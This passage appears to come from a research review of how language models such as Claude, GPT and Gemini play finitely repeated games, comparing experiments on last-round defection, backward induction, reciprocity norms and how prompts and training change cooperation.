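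Passing is just as ambiguous without reasoning, because an agent may pass because it is optimistic about its partner. *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?* found that in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, GPT-4 Turbo cooperated more often than people do and overestimated how much people cooperate.

A better test would pair the centipede game with one where looking one step ahead gives the wrong answer, such as the three-move game used earlier to compare Aumann's and Stalnaker's theorems. In that game Ann can stop for 2 points each, Bob can then stop for 1 each, and if neither stops, Ann chooses between 0 and 3 each. A player who considers only what happens if the partner stops next compares 2 with 1, so stops in the three-move game and takes in the centipede game. A player simply inclined to cooperate continues in the three-move game and passes in the centipede game. Only a player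 who works backwards from the end, and expects the partner to do the same, would continue in the three-move game and take at once in the centipede game.

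## What AI agents do in the last round

In a known last round, defecting earns an agent more, whatever it believes about its partner. The same holds in the donation game that Zhu and colleagues used, where a gift made in the last round can't be repaid later. An agent can see this from the payoffs and the fact that the game is ending, without using backward induction.

Last-round cooperation therefore has fewer possible causes than earlier cooperation. Abels and colleagues list three causes. Reciprocity for the sake of later rewards no longer applies, and a mistaken belief about how the opponent will behave can't make cooperation more rewarding than defection. The third, concern for the other player, can still lead to cooperation, as can norms, reasoning from similarity and misunderstanding.

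Two experiments from 2026 recorded last-round play by recent models. At first sight, they disagree about some of the same ones.

### Ten-round games with 25 models

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials with 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games in which players contribute to a common fund. The prompt stated the current round and the total number of rounds, so the models could tell which round was last.

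Overall cooperation across the 25 models ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Coordination rates varied much less, from 62% to 85%, in games where players gain by matching each other's choices. The table shows how often nine of the models cooperated in selected rounds of the ten-round cooperation games.

| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
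| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 75.6% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0.0% | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 41.1% | 30.4% | 0.0% | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | 7.0% | 5.5% | 1.0% | 616 |
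| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 378 |

Affonso writes in the abstract that Anthropic's frontier models sustain 57% cooperation in the final round. Both Opus models cooperated at that rate and Sonnet 4.6 at roughly that rate, but Sonnet 4.5 cooperated much less. Affonso cites final-round rates of 10 to 20% for people.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth. Affonso compares this to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, which predicts the pattern well. However, an agent that noticed the end only when it arrived would play the same way. GPT-4.1 shows nearly the same drop although it isn't a reasoning model, so an agent doesn't need a long chain of reasoning to defect at the end.

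GPT-5 Nano defected constantly and came closest to the backward induction solution, but an agent that ignored future rounds would make the same moves. Constant defection was also a poor strategy against partners such as grim trigger.

Teo suggests that last-round defection may require a more capable model than Qwen 2.5 32B. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated at the end and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano almost never did.

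### Which partners the 57% includes

The round-by-round figures combine results from all the ten-round cooperation games and all partners. This matters most for the seven models at the top of the table, because they played only against fixed programs. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 of these programs, including one that always defects, one that moves at random and one that does the opposite of its partner's last move.

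Even an agent that never defects first would defect against some of these programs in round 10. Grim trigger would cooperate in that round with 8 of the 13 (62%), and tit-for-tat with 9 or 10, depending on the random program's previous move (73% on average). These figures assume that each program opens with cooperation unless Affonso's description implies otherwise. A final-round cooperation rate of 57% is therefore not far below that of an agent that consistently reciprocates.

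Affonso's other figures allow a rough estimate of how often Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round with partners who had just cooperated. It cooperated in the last round of 41 of its 72 games. It cooperated right after a partner's defection only about 8 times in the whole experiment, so at least 33 of the 41 must have followed a partner's cooperation. On average, 52 of the 72 partners had cooperated in the previous round. If 52 also cooperated in round 9, Opus 4.6 cooperated with 63 to 79% of them in the last round. The same calculation gives 64 to 77% for Opus 4.5, 67 to 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 13 to 45% for Sonnet 4.5.

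The mix of partners has less effect on the change in cooperation between rounds 9 and 10, because both figures come from the same games. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated about as often in both rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating entirely in round 10. It cooperated in none of its 61 games in that round, so its true cooperation rate there is unlikely to be above about 6%.

### Changes between model generations

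Cooperation also changed from one generation of models to the next. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the overall cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. The rate for the still smaller Nano models fell from 15.1% in the GPT-4.1 generation to 1.5% in the GPT-5 generation. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. All these models played against one another and against the programs, so they faced broadly similar partners.

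The larger models show no such steady trend. OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 53.7% for GPT-4.1 to 23.0% for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4% for GPT-5.4. Google's fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's four frontier models all cooperated 69.0 to 71.5% of the time, compared with 39.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Affonso takes this gap as a sign that cooperation grows with capability. Part of the gap may come from Haiku's partners, which included models that hardly ever cooperate. But Haiku also cooperated in only 68.5% of rounds after a partner had cooperated, compared with 88.7 to 92.8% for the frontier Claude models.

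The overall cooperation rate can also stay about the same from one model version to the next while the last-round rate changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 69.0% of all rounds and 32.2% of last rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 70.9% of all rounds and 58.9% of last rounds.

### Twenty rounds with a generous partner

De Melo and colleagues separated the kinds of partner that Affonso pooled. They told each model that it would play an investment game with an anonymous person from an online pool and that the players' points would count as lottery tickets, but a program made the partner's moves. The players chose between a green project (cooperation) and a blue one (defection). The model also learned whether the partner had a good, bad or unknown reputation, and after each round it saw a picture of the partner's face. Some partners looked happy after mutual cooperation, others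 looked regretful, as if they had missed a chance to exploit the model, and the rest kept a neutral expression.

The models' explanations and play reflected how long the game would last. In an explanation after the first of the 20 rounds, Gemini 3 counted 19 rounds remaining. Across 90 games, GPT-5.2 changed its play in exactly the final round, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance.

The table shows how often each model cooperated in the last round with partners who played the generous script. It combines results for the three kinds of facial expression. The first three models are reasoning models, which played 30 games for each reputation. The older models played 117. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with the same design.

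| | Good reputation | Unknown reputation | Bad reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 67% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 98% | 19% |
| People | 57% | 53% | 47% |

People cooperated in 52% of these last rounds overall, far above the 10 to 20% that Affonso cites. A reliably generous partner may account for much of the difference.

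In earlier rounds, GPT-5.2 cooperated readily with generous partners. Its play over the whole game was closest to unconditional cooperation in five of the six conditions where the partner's reputation was good or unknown. Before the last round, de Melo and colleagues asked the models how likely the partner was to cooperate. GPT-5.2's average answer was 88% for partners with a good reputation and a cooperative expression, yet it defected against all of them, so distrust doesn't explain its last move. This pattern and GPT-5's last-round defection in the experiments by Pal and colleagues both fit the view that cooperation can be rational until late in the game.

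**Claude Sonnet 4.6.** Sonnet cooperated in all 90 last rounds with generous partners, far above the 50% that noise alone could produce. It probably wasn't reasoning from similarity, since it had been told that its partner was a person. It generally defected against extortionate partners, so its cooperation wasn't unconditional. A learned norm of reciprocity fits these results best. Sonnet could still be reciprocating out of habit, without considering the end of the game, although de Melo and colleagues set its thinking effort to high or maximum.

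The paper says that Gemini 3 Flash always cooperated with generous partners of good reputation, but its results table shows that the model did so in 26 of 30 games. Gemini's choices closely followed how likely it thought its partner was to cooperate. In the five conditions where its average estimate was 89% or higher, it cooperated in 44 of 50 last rounds. It cooperated in 5 of 10 when the estimate was 81%, in 6 of 20 at 60 to 65%, and in none of 10 at 25%.

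A purely self-interested player would ignore these expectations in the last round, but a player who follows a cooperative norm should take them into account. Gemini's behavior changed near the 80% threshold that Bicchieri's model gives for a norm sensitivity of 1. The match is suggestive, but each condition had only ten games, and the reputation and facial expression could have affected the rating and the move separately.

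### When cooperation earns more

A model may also cooperate or defect in the last round because it has misread the payoffs. De Melo and colleagues ran a control game, called the harmony game, that helps to check this. In it, choosing green earns 8 points if the partner also chooses green and 7 otherwise, while choosing blue earns 7 or 3.

The older models often chose blue anyway. In one explanation, Claude 3.5 wrote that blue would guarantee it at least 7 points, when in fact it would get only 3 if both players chose blue. So Claude 3.5's perfect record of last-round cooperation isn't clear evidence of a norm. It may have matched its partner's moves without working out the payoffs.

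The three reasoning models made no such mistakes, even at minimum thinking effort, except in one game where Sonnet 4.6 switched to blue in round 5 to pressure its partner. A simple misreading of the payoffs therefore probably doesn't explain Sonnet's cooperation or GPT-5.2's defection at the end of the prisoner's dilemma. None of the six open models that de Melo and colleagues tested, including Gemma 4 31B and Llama 4 Scout, reached full cooperation in the harmony game.

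Reasoning alone may not account for the improvement, since the newer models also differ from the older ones in size and training.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 59% of last rounds in Affonso's experiment and in 100% of last rounds with generous partners in the experiment by de Melo and colleagues. The mix of partners can explain most of this difference. If we counted generous and extortionate partners equally in the second experiment, Sonnet's last-round cooperation rate would be much closer to one half.

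Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 1% of last rounds in Affonso's games and in 73% of last rounds with generous partners in the 20-round game. The partners' behavior can't explain this gap, because the model in Affonso's games cooperated only 12.5% of the time even right after a partner had cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash also behaved differently between the experiments. Affonso reports that the Gemini 3 family always defected in round 10, but Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 61% of last rounds with the generous partners.

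The investment story, the supposedly human partner, the faces and the reputations could each have made the models more cooperative. Neither experiment varied all of these separately, so we can't tell which mattered most. If the models cooperated because of a learned norm, that norm seems to depend heavily on how the situation is presented. A model's behavior in the last round of one experiment is a poor guide to what it will do in a different setting.

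### When the best last move is to take everything

Taking as much as possible in the last round doesn't always harm the other players. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game in which agents share a resource that regrows after each round. The paper shows that the group does best if everyone holds back until the last round and then takes all that is left, because the resource is worth nothing afterwards.

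Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran a similar game for 120 rounds with five agents, all using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with its thinking mode off. In one version, the agents shared a lake with up to 100 units of fish. In each round they privately chose how much to take, and the remaining stock then doubled, up to 100. The group could therefore take 50 units in each of the first 119 rounds and all 100 in the last, for a total of 6,050. If the group emptied the lake one round early, it would get 50 units less, because it would take 100 and then 0 instead of 50 and then 100.

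Yuan and colleagues gave five agents sharing a lake a reasoning template that helped them agree on how to divide the fish. These agents kept the lake full for most of the game and used up the fish at the end, while agents given two other templates ran out earlier. A researcher who counted every large harvest as defection would misclassify the first group's final harvest, which was best for all five agents.

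Whether using up the resource is good play or a mistake depends on the timing. Among groups that used the successful template, half had lost the resource by round 12 in a version with a shared pasture, and by round 28 in a version with a polluted river. The collapse usually came in a single round, when the agents divided up the whole stock instead of the half they could safely take.

Agents can also stop cooperating in the last round when continuing would benefit them. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a ten-round game in which a group has to pay 120 units into a common pool to avoid the risk of a shared loss. Qwen3-235B agents paid 2 units in almost every decision through round 9, then paid nothing in 95% of last-round decisions. Their groups almost always finished just short of the target, and every group would have reached it if its members had paid the same amount in the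 last round as in round 9.

An agent that expects the others to stop contributing has no reason to contribute, so mutual distrust could explain this result. Qwen may also have learned that players stop contributing in the last round, and applied that rule where stopping was harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stopped contributing only when the pool had already reached 120. Grok 4.20 made the opposite mistake from Qwen. Its groups reached the target around round 7, but each agent then contributed another 13 units on average.

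### What a predictable last move means for users

Suppose a company uses an agent that cooperates in the last round with anyone who has cooperated so far. De Melo and colleagues point out that a counterparty who knows which model the agent runs on can time its defection. In a ten-round game with the standard payoffs, the counterparty would gain 2 points by defecting only in the last round, and the company would lose 3.

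If the agent punishes defection, the counterparty gains nothing by defecting before the last round. But a last-round defection can still do serious damage if more is at stake in that round, as with a large final payment. If the payoffs in round 10 were ten times as high, the betrayal would leave the company 30 points worse off, more than the 27 it had earned in the first nine rounds.

An agent that always defects in the last round gains 2 points against a partner who doesn't expect this, but an informed partner will defect too, leaving each with 28 points instead of 30. Such a partner may also see less reason to cooperate in round 9. The agent therefore benefits only if other players don't know how it behaves, which is hard to ensure when anyone can test the same model.

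An agent like Gemini 3 Flash can be manipulated in a different way. When the partner had an unknown reputation and played generously, Gemini cooperated in all ten last rounds if the partner's expression stayed neutral, but in only two of ten if the expression was competitive. A counterparty planning to defect at the end could try to look trustworthy, so a company using such an agent should check where the agent's information about reputation comes from.

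Companies can also reduce last-round cheating by not announcing which transaction will be the last, or by holding a deposit that the other side loses if it cheats. They should test an agent's last move in the setting where they plan to use it, and again after each model update. A company that checked only overall cooperation would have noticed almost no difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, even though 4.6 was nearly twice as likely to cooperate in the final rounds of Affonso's study.

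## Whether defection spreads from the last round to earlier ones

Defecting in the last round doesn't require backward induction, so researchers testing for backward induction have to look at when players first defect and whether they do so earlier once they have seen how such games end.

A player could come to defect early by reasoning before its first game or by learning over many games. People mostly do so by learning, and they learn slowly. In most experiments, language models can only use reasoning, because each game starts from a prompt with no record of earlier games.

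### How people learn to defect earlier

Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker published an early experiment on whether defection spreads to earlier rounds in 1986. Their subjects played 25 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, changing partners after each one. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reports that play settled into joint cooperation followed by joint defection. This pattern fitted 17.8% of play in the first five games and 95.6% in the last five. The average round in which subjects intended to start defecting fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25.

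The averages are less reliable than they look. When a partner defected first, Selten and Stoecker had to infer the other player's intention from written comments and stated expectations. They could do this only for some subjects, and those subjects varied from game to game, so part of the drop in the averages may reflect which subjects were included.

Andreoni and Miller's experiment seemed to show the opposite. In two of their treatments, the first defection came, on average, before round 2 in the first game and after round 5 in the last. To explain the conflict, Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one, in which people played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. The payoffs were either easy or difficult. Under the difficult payoffs, people had more to gain from exploiting a partner and more to lose from being exploited.

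In experiments, people learn two things that push the average round of first defection in opposite directions. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they adopt a threshold strategy, which cooperates up to a certain round as long as the partner does and then defects for good. They also learn to set that round earlier. In games of eight or more rounds, less than half of play fitted a threshold strategy at first, and more than three quarters did by the last game in all but one treatment. As the stray early defections disappear, the average first defection moves later, even if nobody has become more cooperative.

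Meanwhile, the thresholds themselves move earlier. In the easy eight-round game, among pairs who both cooperated in round 1, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Cooperation in round 1 was still close to 90% at the end of the experiment, so thirty games were far too few for defection to reach the start.

### Why longer games bring more cooperation

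People cooperate more when a game has more rounds. Many researchers have attributed this to the difficulty of reasoning backwards through a long game, which would support the limited reasoning view. But a longer game also makes cooperation more valuable, and Embrey and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish between these two explanations.

They asked how confident a player must be that the partner plays grim trigger rather than constant defection for grim trigger to be the better choice. With the standard payoffs and *n* rounds, the minimum probability is 1/(2*n* − 3), or 1/17 for ten rounds. The earlier reputation calculation gave a slightly lower value, 1/19, because the player in that calculation also defects in the last round. The table applies their formula to the four versions of the game.

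| Version | Confidence needed | Cooperation in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 85% | Fell quickly to about 20% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | Mostly 40–60% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 39% | Mostly 40–60% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | Rose to nearly 90% |

The difficult eight-round game takes twice as many steps of backward induction as the easy four-round game, but cooperating in it requires almost the same confidence in the partner. People cooperated in round 1 about equally often in both games. Length therefore seems to matter because it changes what players stand to gain, rather than because it makes the reasoning harder. A researcher who finds that a language model cooperates more in longer games should run the same control before concluding that the model can't reason that many rounds ahead.

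### Players who refuse to defect first

Thirty games are enough to detect defection spreading to earlier rounds, but too few to find where it stops. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had the same people play 20 ten-round games a day online, with random, anonymous partners, on 20 consecutive weekdays. Ninety-four people finished, after an average of 375 games each. A player got 7 points for exploiting a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 1 for being exploited.

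The first defection moved to earlier rounds for about a week, but from day 7 on, Mao and colleagues found no significant change from one day to the next. Most players, 58 of the 94, had shifted from full cooperation to defecting from round 10, 9, 8 or 7 onward. In at least 80% of their games, the other 36 cooperated until their partner defected, although they earned less than the rest on every day after the first. Mao and colleagues call them resilient cooperators. Overall cooperation never fell below 84%.

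We can work out from the payoffs why a large minority of such players would halt the slide. Suppose a share *α* of partners never defect first, and everybody else defects from round *m*, where *m* is 9 or lower. A player who stays one step ahead by defecting from round *m* − 1 gets 2*m* + 30 points against either kind of partner. A player who waits until round 10 gets 52 points against a resilient cooperator and 2*m* + 26 against anyone else. Waiting is better if

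52*α* + (1 − *α*)(2*m* + 26) > 2*m* + 30,

which simplifies to *α* > 2/(13 − *m*). The required share is 50% when the others defect from round 9, 40% when they defect from round 8, and 33% when they defect from round 7. As defection spreads, it takes fewer resilient cooperators to make the next step unprofitable. The share in the experiment was 38%, so the slide should have run out at around round 8. The average first defection among the other players settled at 8.2.

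Mao and colleagues also simulated 100 players who learn from their past opponents. Without resilient cooperators, defection spread back to round 1 within 400 games. When 40% of the players were resilient, defection stayed near the last round for at least 4,000 games. The tipping point was about 10%, which also follows from the payoffs. If all other players always defect, a player who waits until round 10 to defect first gets 52 points against a resilient cooperator and 28 against anyone else, while a player who always defects gets 34 and 30, respectively. Waiting therefore scores higher on average if more than 10% of players are resilient.

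Cooperative players mattered less in simulations by Embrey and colleagues, who fitted a learning model to each of their subjects and ran up to 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation declined slowly but stayed above 80% for a very long time. Removing the most cooperative subjects sped up the decline only a little. Giving the same simulated subjects the difficult payoffs had a much larger effect, with cooperation falling below 10% in fewer than 50 games. Mao and colleagues used payoffs that favor cooperation, and their players could guess that they would meet the same people again, so resilient cooperators might not sustain cooperation in a harsher setting.

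Their experiment suggests that single games could mislead people who study language models. On the first day, far more than 36 people seemed to be committed cooperators, but many of them later gave up. Those who stayed committed also had different motives. In the exit survey, some cited their partner's welfare, some fairness and some their own long-run interest, while others gave no reason.

### Five models in ten-round games

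Pal and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B play against one another and against copies of themselves, using the standard payoffs. In one version of the prompt, they told the models that the game would last ten rounds, and in the other that it would last at least ten. Each of the 15 pairings played one game with each version.

No model defected before round 10. When the game lasted exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of all five of its games, while the other four models cooperated throughout. When the game lasted "at least" ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round.

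These findings rest on few games. The 15 games with a known end contain 30 last moves, six of them by GPT-5. Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the models' answers nearly deterministic, so replaying the same games might have added little information, but rewording the prompt could have added more.

Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the models apply backward induction. This accurately describes the models' moves, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 was unable to apply it. A player who defects in round 9 can expect 5 points in that round and 1 in the last. A player who waits until round 10 to defect gets 3 points in round 9, then 5 if the partner cooperates in round 10 or 1 if not. Waiting is better if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate in the last round, and four of GPT-5's five opponents did. GPT-5 earned 32 points against each of those four and 28 against its copy,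 an average of 31.2. Defecting from round 9 would have earned it about 30. A player who had worked through the full induction and correctly guessed how most other models play would have made the same moves.

### The last round compared with a single round

In a control experiment, Pal and colleagues had the models play a single round with the same payoffs and told them there would be no further interaction. In another, they told the models the probability that the game would end after each round. The table compares these conditions with the tenth round of the ten-round game. The first two columns of figures come from 50 trials per model, and the last from six moves.

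| Cooperation by | Single round | First round, 50% chance of another | Round 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 20% or 46% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(The paper's raw counts give the lower figure for Gemini, and its table of estimated strategies the higher one.)

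GPT-5 is the only model that consistently cooperated when another round was possible and defected when none was, which is what a self-interested player should do.

The behavior of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o is more puzzling. Both always defected in a single round, so a general reluctance to defect doesn't explain why they cooperated in a last round with the same payoffs. They may have failed to connect "round 10" with the statement that the game lasts ten rounds, or they may have followed a norm of reciprocity. On Bicchieri's account, a player who follows such a norm can defect against a stranger it has no reason to trust and still cooperate with a partner who has cooperated nine times. Repeating in the round 10 prompt that there will be no further interaction would help to decide between these explanations. A model that had overlooked the end should then defect, while one that was returning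 its partner's cooperation should still cooperate.

Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in all three conditions. It may have a general disposition to cooperate, or it may never have identified which move earns more.

### Uncertain endings and added instructions

Pal and colleagues tested stopping probabilities of 1%, 10%, 20% and 50%. For each, they recorded a model's first move and its replies to the four possible outcomes of a previous round, for a total of 1,000 decisions per model. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 50%. All four stopping probabilities meet that condition, so a model that kept cooperating at every one of them was not making a mistake.

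Claude's replies were identical in every condition. It cooperated unless its partner had just exploited it, and after a round of mutual defection it went back to cooperating. A partner who always defects therefore earns 5 points, then 1, then 5 again. This averages 3 per round, the same as steady cooperation, but it is worth more if the game may stop at any time, because the 5 comes first. Llama played almost pure grim trigger, which doesn't have this weakness.

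When the chance of the game stopping rose from 1% to 50%, GPT-5 still cooperated in the first round, but after exploiting its partner it returned to cooperation in 9 of 50 trials, down from 43. Gemini cooperated less in the first round as the expected game got shorter. A model that only recalled one answer for finite games and another for open-ended ones would not have shown such gradual changes.

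Besides the instruction to maximize points, Pal and colleagues tested other one-sentence additions to their basic prompt. With "Think about winning", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o never cooperated in the first round, while GPT-5 did so in 49 of 50 trials and Llama in all 50. With any of four sentences that discouraged exploitation or appealed to fairness, the partner's welfare or saintliness, all five models always cooperated in the first round. The prompts specified no last round, so these results aren't evidence of unravelling. Pal and colleagues did not combine the instructions with the ten-round game, so we don't know whether an instruction to maximize points would lead GPT-5 to defect in round 9.

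### Qwen 2.5 and the final round of a common fund

Games with a common fund offer another way to look for a decline in cooperation, because people's contributions usually shrink from round to round. Teo gave each of four agents 20 tokens per round. Every token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to each agent, so a contributor lost 0.6 tokens for each one put in, and the other three gained 1.2 in total. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens per round instead of 20. When the last round is known, backward induction leads to no contributions in any round.

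In the human data Teo used for comparison, 96 people in St. Gallen lowered their contributions by an average of 0.91 tokens per round. The Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, raised theirs by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. Teo tried 360 combinations of model size, temperature and other settings, and none reproduced the human decline. Contributions fell in only a few combinations, all of which used the 3-billion-parameter model and a prompt that stressed competition.

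The 32-billion-parameter model responded to what others gave. When the prompt stated the other agents' average contribution, the model raised its own by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, depending on the temperature. Conditional cooperators among people fall in about the same range. Human groups usually include a few people who give little, which can lead the others to give less. In the repeated game, though, the model played with copies of itself, so its group may have had no low contributor to start such a decline.

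As noted earlier, this model gave more under an indefinite horizon but hardly ever reacted when the prompt marked the last round. Giving more was a change in the right direction, because each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, which is enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Teo treats the one temperature at which marking the last round made a difference as noise, and concludes that the model reacted to the kind of game but not to where it was in the game.

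Teo limits this conclusion to models of the size tested. The much larger Qwen3-235B did react to the last round in the shared-loss game described in the previous section, but it didn't anticipate that round in earlier ones.

### Small models that remember earlier games

*SODE* comes closest to the human experiments, because its agents receive a record of earlier games. The five agents in each society run the same model. In each episode every pair plays ten rounds, and the prompt gives the length of the game and the goal of maximizing the total score. The experiment covered two ordinary instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and three reasoning models, Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo 3 7B Think, all of them small and open.

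Some agents defected early by chance, and others switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. They did not clearly follow the human pattern of cooperating at first and then defecting a little earlier in each episode. Embrey and colleagues saw the same irregular play in human beginners. In both cases, the average round of first defection mixes accidental defections with planned ones.

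The form of the record also affects what the agents could learn. *SODE* describes the record as anonymous totals of past moves, but the prompt template in its appendix lists earlier games move by move. An agent that saw only totals could learn how often others defect but not when, so it could not learn to defect one round before them.

The experiment also included societies in which two of the five agents were artificial resilient cooperators, instructed to forgive occasional defections and not to exploit the final rounds. The effect on the other three agents varied by model. Compared with societies without such cooperators, their first defection came 1.3 rounds later with Qwen3 8B and half a round later with DeepSeek, but 2.9 rounds earlier with Gemma. The timing hardly changed with Olmo and Llama.

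The instructed agents were less steady than their human counterparts. In these mixed societies, they defected earlier than in societies where all five agents had the instructions, by about 1 round with Qwen and 6.5 with Gemma. Some of these defections may have followed the instructions, which allowed a brief punishment after a partner's defection.

In a separate task, the models played 30 rounds against generous or extortionate programs. Qwen3 8B often chose its move by comparing the expected points for a single round. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns an expected 3*p* points and defecting earns 4*p* + 1, so defecting is better. This is the causal decision theorist's calculation from earlier. It is correct for the last round, but Qwen used it in round 3, when its move could still affect the partner's later moves.

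*SODE* then added a sentence to the prompt, reminding the model that the best move for one round may not lead to the highest total score. Qwen had cooperated 53 percentage points more with generous programs than with extortionate ones, and the reminder widened this gap to 80 points. In ten-round societies with two instructed cooperators, Qwen cooperated more with the reminder and first defected later. The reminder made little difference to Llama.

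Given this result, Qwen seems to have defected early because it ignored later rounds rather than reasoning back from them. A player who defects early because of backward induction is already thinking about the total score, so the reminder should not change its play. A researcher who recorded only the round of the first defection could easily confuse the two causes.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

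GPT-5 showed the clearest last-round defection in these studies, without any sign that defection spread to earlier rounds. As explained earlier, this pattern fits a concern for reputation, a single step of reasoning, or a cooperative norm combined with distrust at the end. GPT-5.2's play in the 20-round game is evidence against the distrust explanation, at least for that newer model, but not against the other two.

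Researchers could separate them with the test suggested earlier, where the prompt tells the model when its partner will start to defect, and vary that round from game to game. If the model always starts to defect one round before its partner does, it can take the second step of the induction, so its cooperation in round 9 with an unknown partner must come from its beliefs about that partner.

A second experiment would repeat the human studies with a model that defects in the last round. Copies of it would play many ten-round games, with every move from earlier games included in each prompt. An agent that defected in round 9 would score higher in this population, unlike in the mixed group that GPT-5 faced. The experiment would track when pairs who cooperated in round 1 first defect, as Embrey and colleagues did, and would include matching games with an indefinite horizon. If cooperation declines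 equally in both sets of games, the agents have become distrustful in general, but if it declines only under the known horizon, and from the end backwards, they are learning to defect earlier because they know when the game ends.

Researchers could also write the record of past games themselves. Suppose it lists games with the standard payoffs in which some partners were resilient, meaning they never defected first, and the rest defected from round 8. By the same reasoning as for human players, a self-interested agent should defect from round 7 if fewer than a third of the partners were resilient, and wait until round 10 if more than a third were. Agents that merely lose trust should cooperate less as the share of defectors grows, with no sudden change at one third. An agent with a firm cooperative norm should never defect first, at least if most partners in the record cooperated to the end.

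## How training, reasoning and instructions change play

Researchers can learn why a model cooperates by separately varying how long it reasons, what its training rewards, and how the prompt is worded. If the model cooperates because its reasoning is limited, more reasoning should reduce cooperation. If cooperation is rational until late in the game, more reasoning should remove it only near the end. If cooperation is a learned norm, further training might remove it, but an irrelevant change of wording shouldn't.

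### More reasoning in a single round

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play one round of a game in which four players each keep their money or give it to a common fund. The fund doubles and the players share it equally, so each player gets back half of what they give. Everyone does better if all four give than if nobody does, but each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the others do.

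GPT-4o cooperated in 96 of 100 trials when it chose directly. When Li and Shirado had it break the decision into steps and work through them first, cooperation dropped sharply at five or six steps and was 33% at 15 steps. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by 57.7%.

Longer reasoning may not be the only cause. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps itself, and in one five-step example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". A step like that gives the model a goal as well as making its reasoning longer.

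The result also can't show backward induction, because a single round has no later round to reason back from. Keeping the money always pays more, so choosing it takes only dominance reasoning. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, dominance reasoning determines the best move only in round 10, because reasoning back to round 1 also requires predicting what the partner will do in later rounds.

Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials per game. The table shows how often each cooperated.

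| Without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Common fund |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only clear case of the same model tested with reasoning off and on, and its cooperation hardly changed. The other comparisons are between models that also differ in training, so we can't attribute the large drops in cooperation to the reasoning itself.

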